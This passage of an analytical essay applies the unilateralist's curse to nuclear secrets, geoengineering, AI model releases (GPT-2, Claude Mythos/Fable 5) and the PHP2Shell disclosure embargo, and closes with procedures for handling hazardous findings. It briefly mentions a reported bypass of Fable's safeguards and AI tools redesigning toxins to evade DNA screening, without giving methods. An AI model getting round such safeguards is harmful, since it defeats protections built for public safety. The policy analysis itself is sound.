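Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also worked out in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. He assumed that others had reached the same conclusion and chose to tell nobody. After Germany invaded Poland, he decided that Britain needed the bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he confided in colleagues in Liverpool.

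Bostrom and colleagues suggest this as a possible case of the curse, saying that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. That overstates his role. The French paper had already prompted a warning to the British government that spring, and in 1940 two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb was feasible with far less uranium than anyone had supposed. Rotblat also told a few trusted people in a country at war, a much smaller step than publishing.

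In 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, and he left at the end of that year after hearing that Germany had abandoned its own attempt. He came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. Few people who make such a decision get evidence this clear, but it came five years late. He could stop working on the bomb, but he could not take back what he had told his colleagues. Leaving on his own raised none of the difficulties of disclosing information on his own, because the project continued without him and his departure forced nothing on anyone else.

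### The Progressive case

In 1979 the *Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff thought secrecy let a security elite settle nuclear policy without public scrutiny. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought the benefit was greater. Bostrom and colleagues say four governments were thought to know the secret, although five had tested hydrogen bombs by then. None had revealed it, but their silence was only weak evidence that publication would harm the world, since each had a military advantage to protect.

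Morland had no security clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The government learned of the article before it appeared and sued. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction against publication. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom, but a mistaken ruling in its favour could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The magazine appealed. That September a newspaper in the same city printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had independently worked out much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the *Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeal court never ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

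The lawsuit could restrain one magazine but not others who could assemble the same facts. It also made the article famous and confirmed that officials took its contents seriously, which readers could not otherwise have known.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. South Africa dismantled its simpler nuclear weapons about a decade after the article was published, and Pakistan has never tested a hydrogen bomb. India said in 1998 that it had tested one, though many foreign experts doubted that it had fully worked. The article was an idea hazard, and a government still needed an ordinary atomic bomb and years of engineering to use it. States able to do that work could probably have found the idea themselves. There is also little evidence of the promised benefit, since small groups of officials still make most decisions about nuclear weapons and nobody has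 shown that the article changed any of them.

### Why cooling the planet fits the model

Unlike revealing a secret, which takes a single disclosure, cooling the planet would take years of continuous work. Large volcanic eruptions put sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate this with aircraft or balloons. Engineers estimate that a modest programme would cost a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of governments could afford.

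In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, twenty countries consider releasing such particles, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead, lowering the global temperature by almost a degree. In their model, if the project's true value were −1, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of twenty naive governments would go ahead. Armstrong adds that most cities could afford it too, which is an overstatement because few have billions to spare every year. Suitable high-altitude aircraft also don't yet exist.

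His doubt that any small actor could persist against the world's objections is more convincing, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. A programme therefore needs constant flights from known airfields, and other countries would have time to threaten sanctions or ground the aircraft. The risk depends on how many governments could withstand that pressure. If five could, the chance that at least one government wrongly goes ahead falls from 97% to 58%, which is still high.

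The pressure would also weaken over time, because temperatures would rebound sharply if a programme that had hidden years of warming stopped abruptly. Objectors could safely demand an immediate halt in the first year or two, but after thirty years they would have to negotiate a gradual one.

### Balloons, start-ups and public trials

Small private releases of sulphur dioxide have already begun. SRM360's *SATAN*, an entry in a tracker of outdoor experiments, describes a British researcher's 2022 balloon launch, which released about 400 grams. Make Sunsets, an American company, sells "cooling credits" to pay for its balloons. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* reports more than 160 launches and 140 kilograms of sulphur dioxide since February 2023. Pinatubo released roughly a hundred million times as much, so the effect of these launches on the climate is negligible.

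Governments objected to Make Sunsets' launches but did not stop them. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, after the company's founder launched balloons there. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from the company. EPA's *Government Action* calls the quantity released "extraordinarily low" and says the agency is reviewing whether it has the power to halt the launches, especially if they grow. US law requires anyone modifying the weather to report it ten days in advance, but the agency that collects the reports does not regulate the activity. The company may run out of money before any government stops it. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that it has 13 months of cash left.

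Make Sunsets has therefore continued for almost four years despite widespread objections, but only on a scale too small to be worth stopping. Its case does not test Armstrong's doubt, which is about projects with global consequences.

Stardust Solutions, a US–Israeli company, has far more money. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (2026) puts its funding at $75 million. The company is developing particles of silica and calcium carbonate, which it says would be safer than sulphates, and hopes to sell governments a complete system for releasing and monitoring them. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, a 2023 investor pitch said the company had already run outdoor experiments, which it had not made public. The company replied that these were equipment checks using ordinary materials, such as the white smoke from air shows. It reportedly has no current plans for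 outdoor tests.

In April 2026 Stardust published its own safety guidelines. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that works on governance of this technology, objected that nobody could independently verify compliance and that a company can't claim to be transparent while keeping its particle secret. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised to disclose the particle's composition and open the work to outside checks.

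Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* reports that Stardust also says it won't deploy anything until governments authorise it. This rules out the company acting alone, but the number of governments that have to agree matters a great deal. If one paying government were enough, Stardust would increase the number of states able to act by selling the capability to governments that could not have developed it themselves.

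Publicly funded researchers have been much more restrained. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public programme, worth £56.8 million. One of its trials, described in SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, will carry a box of mineral dust into the stratosphere between 2026 and 2028 and bring it back without releasing any. Harvard University planned a balloon experiment that would eventually have released a kilogram or two of material. In 2021 its Swedish hosts cancelled even an equipment test after objections from the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. Objections at this scale have mostly stopped the people who were willing to listen to them. The researchers who sought consent released nothing, while Make Sunsets released 140 kilograms without waiting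 for it.

Some American states have responded with bans. The University of Houston Law Center (2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, but only Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted outright prohibitions. The Center recommends permits instead, which would forbid unauthorised releases but allow supervised research. A state ban offers little protection against the unilateralist's curse, because particles released elsewhere would still spread around the world. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says there is no international consensus on how to regulate the technology.

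Researchers disagree about whether research on the technology should continue. In *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026), legal, social and natural scientists argue that international law requires countries not to develop the technology or test it outdoors. They reason that only full-scale use could reveal its effects on the climate, and by then people would be living with the consequences. A May 2026 working paper from the United Nations Environment Programme found that the technology is not currently a viable response to climate change, but called further research under global oversight prudent.

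The scientists are right that no small test can show what would happen to rainfall across a continent. Small tests can still answer narrower questions, such as how a particle affects the ozone layer's chemistry, and a bad enough result would be a reason to stop. Governments that never intend to use the technology may also need this knowledge to judge what another country's programme would do to them. The risk is that research makes deployment more likely by creating experts, companies and equipment. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Iceland on deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but is still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

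### Different estimates or different interests

In the example of the twenty countries, cooling has a single value that every country is trying to estimate. Real countries could agree on every forecast and still want different temperatures. Suppose five governments accept the same climate model and would ideally like to cool the planet by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 degrees. Any of them can add particles, but none can easily remove them. The country that wants the most cooling releases enough for 1.2 degrees, and the other four get the same cooling, even if their farmers lose more than its farmers gain. Economists call this the free-driver problem.

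As with the teams racing to build AI, nobody has made a mistake, so sharing evidence would change nothing. The hottest country might settle for less cooling if the others paid for part of its adaptation to heat, or if they threatened its trade. A vote would result in 0.4 degrees, but the hottest country would have to accept a result it correctly expects to be worse for itself. That is a much greater sacrifice than someone who shares the group's aims makes by following the principle of conformity.

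One can tell the two problems apart by asking whether a government would change its plan if it believed its neighbour's forecasts. If it would, scientists from both countries should compare their models; otherwise, the governments need to bargain.

Simulated negotiations suggest that bargaining would be difficult. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day exercises in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. None produced an agreement on how to govern aerosol injection. Rivalry and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern about the climate did, and states exploited the vague boundary between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. The organisers gave the players their aims and red lines, so the exercises can't show how often real talks would fail. But the players often overlooked the scientists in the room, which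 is a reason not to rely on Armstrong's long negotiations to make countries compare their estimates.

Shared monitoring would help with both problems by exposing mistaken forecasts and secret releases. In the simulated talks, countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms. In a related scenario set in 2036, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can find out whether the accusation is true.

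## Cases from artificial intelligence and software security

A company that has trained an AI model can release it worldwide in an afternoon by putting its files online, whereas a government that wanted to cool the planet would need years of flights, which its neighbours could watch. AI companies have argued since 2019 about when to release models this way. Software engineers have argued for much longer about when to reveal a security flaw, and the two debates had merged by 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding these flaws.

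### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse, and the full model in November.

Other people could copy the work from OpenAI's description. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to do so and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August two young researchers from Brown University released their own full-size copy, which had taken about $50,000 of computing. They reasoned that anyone with bad intentions could do the same, and that researchers needed a model to study. This fits the unilateralist's curse quite well, at least if release was a mistake.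 Leahy held back, but the Brown researchers took a more favourable view of release, and their copy removed most of the effect of OpenAI's restraint more than two months before OpenAI ended it.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people now remember the episode as a false alarm, but GPT-2 may have been harmless only because it was too crude to help a propagandist much. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people had misused GPT-2's successor in ways the company had not expected, such as advertising dubious medical products. Staging the release delayed the full version of GPT-2 by nine months, but OpenAI could have stopped at a small version if that version had caused trouble.

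### Why nobody can recall a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, change it with further training or pass it on. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that once a company has released weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw the model. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can still refuse a customer, add a filter or shut the service down.

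*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) nevertheless makes a strong case for openness. Developers in poorer countries can adapt an open model cheaply to local needs. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments, users can keep their data on their own computers, and many outsiders can look for faults that one company's staff might miss. Closed models also concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies.

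The argument that openness helps people fix faults is stronger for ordinary software than for AI models. A volunteer who finds a bug in an open-source program can offer everyone a fix, but a dangerous ability remains in every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. The argument that closed weights concentrate power is harder to answer, since keeping them closed does leave a few companies in control of who may use them.

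### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system famous for its security. The model had also worked out how to exploit many of the flaws, almost entirely without human help. Anthropic expected other AI developers to build equally capable models before long, and thought some of them might be less careful.

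Anthropic therefore chose managed access, giving a hazardous tool only to vetted users, under conditions. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

The plan resembles telling only the engineers who can repair a water supply about a fault in it. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the details yet. This dealt with the data hazard, but the announcement was still an idea hazard because every rival learned from it that a model could find such flaws. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic also published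 a 244-page account of a model it did not intend to release. The publicity was probably worth the risk, because software maintainers could not prepare for something they had never heard of, and the most capable rivals would soon have found out anyway.

According to Just Security, reports emerged later in April that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. Managed access always risks letting in outsiders, just as asking advisers about a secret risks leaking it. But an outsider with a login does not have the model's weights, so the company can cut him off, although he keeps whatever he has learned.

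By 22 May about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. In early June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). More organisations could repair more software, but each one was also another possible source of leaks.

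### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos called Fable 5. According to the Stimson Center, the underlying model was the same, but safeguards passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. They also passed on attempts at distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Fable notified users when it switched models, except in cases of distillation. AI researchers objected to this secrecy, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

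The next day Amazon told senior White House officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The White House imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with and withdrew both models completely. By October it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

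Anthropic was able to withdraw the models because it had kept the weights. If it had published them, anyone could have run the models without the safeguards, and neither the company nor the White House could have stopped them. But the same events also support the worry about power. Users all over the world lost a tool because of a decision made in Washington, and Stimson expects some countries to turn to Chinese models instead. Stimson also notes that Anthropic and the administration had recently clashed over military use of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment.

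### One company deciding for everyone

Many people were glad that Anthropic held Mythos back. Just Security also welcomes the decision but considers it alarming that the outcome depended on a company's goodwill. No regulator had the authority to require this restraint, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model. The leaders of the next company to build a model with the same abilities might judge that rapid release is right. This is the unilateralist's curse, though Just Security doesn't use the term.

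A proposal in *Just Security* would let regulators test a model before its release and pause the release if the model crossed a set threshold of harm. Existing laws in California and New York make developers disclose what their most advanced models can do, but don't let officials stop a release. European Union law requires companies to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify by how much. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a *TIME* article about several leading companies that now restrict their most capable models, and about who should govern access to them.

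*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) raised a broader objection before Mythos existed. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. AI companies, by contrast, ask almost none of the eight billion people they put at risk. Häggström accepts that giving everyone affected a veto would block nearly every large project. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the risk and candidates campaign on it.

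He also shows why judging each release separately is dangerous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in order to develop AI at all. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk for every new model, and the risks were independent, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The real risk of a typical release may be far below 2%, but smaller risks also accumulate when companies take them repeatedly.

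The objection that one company decided for everyone is much stronger against a release than against a refusal. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, its rivals remained free to release whatever they had. Anthropic did decide who would get a head start, and it chose mainly large American companies. It seems to have seen the difficulty, since it suggested in the April announcement that an independent body might eventually be a better place for such projects.

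### What restraint by one company can achieve

Holding back a model mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the most advanced ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview starting sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. Stimson concludes that governments should focus on repairing and strengthening software, though it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. Restriction and repair are more compatible than Stimson suggests, because Glasswing was meant to get software repaired during the delay.

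Sometimes restraint doesn't even delay the outcome it is meant to prevent. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement still allowed a broad range of military uses.

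Anthropic also weakened its own promise to delay models that might pose a catastrophic risk at about that time. Under the revised policy it will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This makes some sense for a single company, because if one of several equal competitors delays, the public is still exposed to risk from the others. But if every company followed the same policy, none would have a significant lead in a close race, so none would delay. That is also when they would be under the most pressure to cut testing short. Each company would also judge for itself whether it had such a lead. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had themselves to blame. He thinks there might have been less of a race if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

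Some people inside the companies came to want rules set from outside. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

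In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

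David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The charge is plausible for assessments and resident evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would hold back the leaders most and give everyone behind them time to catch up. A more serious weakness is that an American law could not make a Chinese company wait, which is presumably why the employees' letter asked for an international effort.

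### How much is the curse and how much is competition

A company that goes ahead with a dangerous model may think the danger is small, or it may fear losing to a rival. One test is whether it would welcome a rule that slowed every company equally. A company that was worried but felt trapped in a race would want such a rule, while one that saw little danger would have no reason to want it.

By this test, competition was the main thing holding back the leaders who supported a slowdown in September. The evidence is limited, because leaders give up nothing by supporting a slowdown until there is a law to obey, and an established company might like the rule for the reason Sacks gives. The evidence also doesn't cover developers who didn't join the call. Some of them may sincerely believe the warnings are exaggerated, and better evidence could change their minds.

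Competition and optimism about the risk can both drive the same race. Suppose four of five companies would wait a year if the others did, but the fifth thinks the danger is negligible and carries on. The other four then carry on too, to avoid falling behind. Four companies would give competition as their reason and only one would give optimism, yet persuading that one would allow all five to stop. If the fifth company were carrying on only for profit, persuasion would not stop it, and the others would need a rule with penalties.

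The Mythos decisions don't fit either explanation neatly. No other company is known to have had an equally capable model in April and released it. Anthropic may have released Fable two months later because its safeguards had improved, which it had said from the start would be its condition for wider release. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

### The PHP flaws

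By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The maintainers first had trouble because too many people could veto action, and later because too many could act alone.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of the worse flaw to 2024. The security team thought of several repairs, but each would have broken something else. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The team was also short of staff, and nobody had found a practical attack. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure, and the team has begun moving to majority decisions. This was close to a spoiler case, since a few doubters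 could block any particular repair and the flaw stayed open.

AI made the matter urgent. On 30 July a security firm called Calif began examining PHP through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. On 11 August Calif showed that an attack was possible, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Another firm, Wiz, reported it on 24 August. After three reports in two weeks, the maintainers had to assume that attackers could find the flaw too.

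They still needed time. Daubois (2026) says in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the repair touched 390 files. Most users get PHP from distributors, who needed the repair in advance to have their own versions ready. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the team also helped prepare repairs for versions it no longer supported and worked with firewall companies on rules to block attacks. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the team couldn't reach. Eventually close to 100 vendors were working under an embargo, an agreement to say and release nothing before a set time.

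The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, then leaked in several places two days before the planned release on 22 October. An anonymous post appeared on a technology forum, and screenshots remained after the post was gone. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a user responsible for the leak had not known of any restrictions. Calif published a video of a working attack by mistake, and according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Another security company, watchTowr, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Of these, only watchTowr clearly knew about the embargo and chose to speak anyway. A norm against acting alone does little to prevent accidents or disclosures by people who don't know about the embargo.

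Daubois says the rumours conveyed how serious the flaws were, but most of the details were wrong. For instance, the most widely repeated workaround protected against only one of the two flaws. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day but could not release the repair any sooner because distributors were still packaging it.

The security company Chainguard did not wait for the embargo to end. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives the time of Chainguard's release, and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives some of the later times in the table.

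| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired software |
| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec blocks an attempted attack |
| 21 October, 13:34 | Official records of the flaws appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the repairs |

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons for releasing early. He said that after a tip that something was coming in PHP, his company had found the problem in one night by giving an AI model a basic prompt. He also said that much of the information was already public, and that several vendors had confirmed real attacks, which under the usual guidelines allows early release. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there were no confirmed attacks, only people probing, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating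 with the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. The Foundation complained that attackers could study Chainguard's repaired software to find the flaws while everyone else was still unprotected.

Of the software and AI cases, this one fits the unilateralist's curse most closely. Nearly 100 vendors had the repair, and any of them could have released it. One vendor thought that release would do more good than harm, and its decision ended the embargo for all the others, who had kept to an agreement meant to prevent harm. An embargo of this size is fragile even among sensible people, because one early release can break it.

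Chainguard sells secure software, so commercial motives may have contributed, although it made the repaired versions available to everyone. Lorenc also consulted several researchers in a video call before he acted. But the dispute depended on whether any attack had succeeded, and he could have asked the PHP team. The team already knew the secret, so asking would not have revealed it.

Chainguard's six hours may not have hurt anyone. The maintainers knew of no working attack when they released the repairs. Attempts had begun on 17 October, before the leak (Arghire, 2026, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so Lorenc was right that someone was trying. On 22 October, Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. That evening the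 security company Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attack. The next day, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported that dozens of experts had also said no attempt had succeeded.

Real breaches followed, though apparently on a small scale as of late October (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported on 28 October that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes the theft of login secrets from a European government body, with signs that the attackers used AI agents.

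The precautions also caused disruption, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline and banks in Japan interrupted their services. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. The small number of breaches could mean that the flaws were hard to exploit or that the defenders worked quickly. But Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be repaired. If attacks had been easy, many of those systems should have been breached by now, so the difficulty of the attack probably explains more than the speed of the repairs. Firewall rules may also have protected some of them. The maintainers could not have relied on any of this in August, when they had seen a working attack.

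*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one left over from October. Lorenc says Chainguard has been dealing with hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. At that rate, if only one embargo in a hundred failed, several would fail every day.

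## Procedures for handling a risky finding or project

An embargo comes late in the handling of a dangerous finding. Once nearly 100 vendors had the PHP fix, the maintainers could decide little beyond when to release it. People who consider the danger before starting the work have more options, including not doing it.

### Screening before the work begins

Lewis and colleagues want researchers to assess foreseeable hazards before creating them, because withdrawing a paper shows attackers which results experts fear, while cancelling an experiment leaves no results to steal. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, reviewed how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security specialists handle dangerous information. They give AI companies the same advice, because restrictions are more burdensome once someone has written the paper or built the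 model.

The researcher does the first check, since nobody else knows her plan. She lists the results the work might produce, including ones she isn't looking for, and considers what a hostile reader could do with each. She looks for a safer way to answer the same question and decides in advance which results would make her stop. A colleague from outside the project should also review the list, because the researcher wants the work to go ahead. If the Lisbon director had done this before anyone in her laboratory studied what would make the cattle virus spread, she could have talked to the other four directors without giving away a result.

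Some dangers escape any such check. The mousepox team, for example, was only trying to control mice. Lists of dangerous organisms and experiments are easy to apply but have gaps. American rules on dual-use research used to cover seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and Lewis and colleagues could easily imagine hazardous work that fell outside those rules.

A broader screen has the opposite problem. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is hazardous, and a screen catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 proposals, it catches eight of the ten hazardous ones and raises about 500 false alarms. Reviewers then see more than 60 harmless proposals for each hazardous one, and they may start approving everything. The first check should therefore take minutes, so that reviewers have time for the few proposals that still seem worrying after a second look.

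### Consulting a small circle

A researcher who already has a worrying result needs advice, but each adviser could leak it. Two or three advisers are usually enough. At least one should understand the science, and another should know what attackers can do. Wasil and colleagues point out that biologists aren't normally trained to think about security, and that a proper assessment may depend on classified information about terrorist groups. None of the advisers should gain from the paper, and ideally they should not all have learned the subject from the same people.

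The Lisbon director can begin with a description that leaves out the finding. She might say that she has a result about how an animal virus spreads, and that someone could misuse it. An adviser can then say whether he is the right person to ask, whether he has a conflict of interest and how they can talk securely. She names the virus only if he can't help without knowing it, and describes the change last, if at all. An adviser can often estimate how likely terrorists are to attempt such an attack without seeing a genetic sequence.

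They should also agree on who else may receive the information. Computer security teams label information with the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients may tell nobody if the label is red, only people who need to know if it is amber, trusted colleagues if it is green, and anyone if it is white. A label like this might have prevented one of the PHP leaks, which came from a forum user who didn't know of any restrictions.

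Each adviser should write down an estimate before hearing the researcher's or anyone else's. The researcher should choose all her advisers before asking the first, and keep every answer. Otherwise she could go on asking until somebody approves, and her choice of advisers would reintroduce the unilateralist's curse.

An abstract description of a finding keeps the details secret, but it also hides the author's mistakes from her advisers. An adviser told only that a new toxin resisted every antitoxin could not have discovered that one of them worked. At least one adviser therefore needs enough detail to check whether the finding is true. The author may also unintentionally describe the benefits more vividly than the dangers.

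### The decision, the reasons and a date

Someone other than the author should make the decision if possible. Wasil and colleagues suggest that each AI company set up a review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. At the publication rates of the time, they expected such a board to review only three to ten decisions in full. They let each company choose whether the board's decisions are binding. The main weakness is that members work for the company, so a member who knows that its leaders are eager to release a model may fear retaliation for objecting.

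Whoever decides should write down the expected benefit and harm, the best objection, what information to withhold and from whom, and what evidence would reverse the decision. The technical details belong in a separate, better protected file, since a careful account of how to misuse a finding is hazardous. Because these decisions produce so little feedback, this record may be the only way to check later whether the reasoning was sound. It also gives a scientist who disagrees with a refusal something specific to challenge.

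Wasil and colleagues propose a questionnaire about catastrophic risk for researchers to complete before a release, citing evidence that hospital checklists catch risks and reduce fatal complications. They also warn that people may fill it in as a formality or use it to justify what they have already decided. Researchers will have less to justify if they answer the questions before they have results.

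The decision also needs a review date, because secrecy loses its value once others have the information. If a finding has a 30% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that someone else will have it is about 50% within two years and 83% within five. An annual review would make sense, but one after five years would probably come too late. If the review is missed, the finding should stay private, since only publication is irreversible. This default makes it easy for secrecy to continue through neglect, so the record should name the person responsible for the review.

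### Forms of release

The choice is seldom between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares the main options.

| Form of release | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Many defenders need the finding, or attackers already have it | The judgement was wrong, since nobody can undo it |
| Delay | Defenders need a limited amount of time | Someone else finds or leaks the information first |
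| Redaction | The danger lies in a detail that few readers need | The rest of the paper is enough to reconstruct it, or nobody can check the missing part |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | A few known people can repair the flaw | The repair stalls, or one participant releases early |
| Managed access | Many people have good reasons to see the details | Vetting admits the wrong people or excludes the right ones |

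Wasil and colleagues propose a way to delay publishing AI research. A team writes up its finding and stores it in an encrypted archive with a time stamp. It publishes when another team announces something similar, and may also publish if nobody has done so after a set period. The time stamp proves who was first, so the team risks less credit by waiting. Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs in a similar way in the 1670s by first publishing it as an anagram. Gregory Breit's 1940 promise to print physicists' papers later with their original dates served the same purpose.

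The authors would still share the credit with whoever published first, as Wasil and colleagues concede, and someone would have to judge which findings are similar enough. A second paper would also confirm the first, which would help an attacker who wasn't sure whether to believe it. And if five teams archive the same finding with different time limits, the team with the shortest limit can decide for all of them.

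Researchers can redact a result simply by not pointing out how someone could misuse it. Lewis and colleagues mention this, along with relying on technical language that outsiders struggle to read, but they warn that such language may offer less protection as scientific papers become easier to understand. AI models can already explain much of it to anyone who asks.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which the PHP team attempted, the public hears about a flaw only once a repair is ready. The finder often sets a deadline so that the maintainers can't leave the flaw open indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that helps people handle these disclosures, has published guidance on the process. Coordinated disclosure works less well in most of biology, because nobody can repair a weakness in every human immune system. It can still work when the weakness is in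 a computer system that protects against biological attack.

### AI-designed toxins and DNA screening

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper about one of these exceptions. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's authors, describes how his team found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this software missed them. The team discovered the weakness in late 2023 while preparing for a workshop, and worked only on computers.

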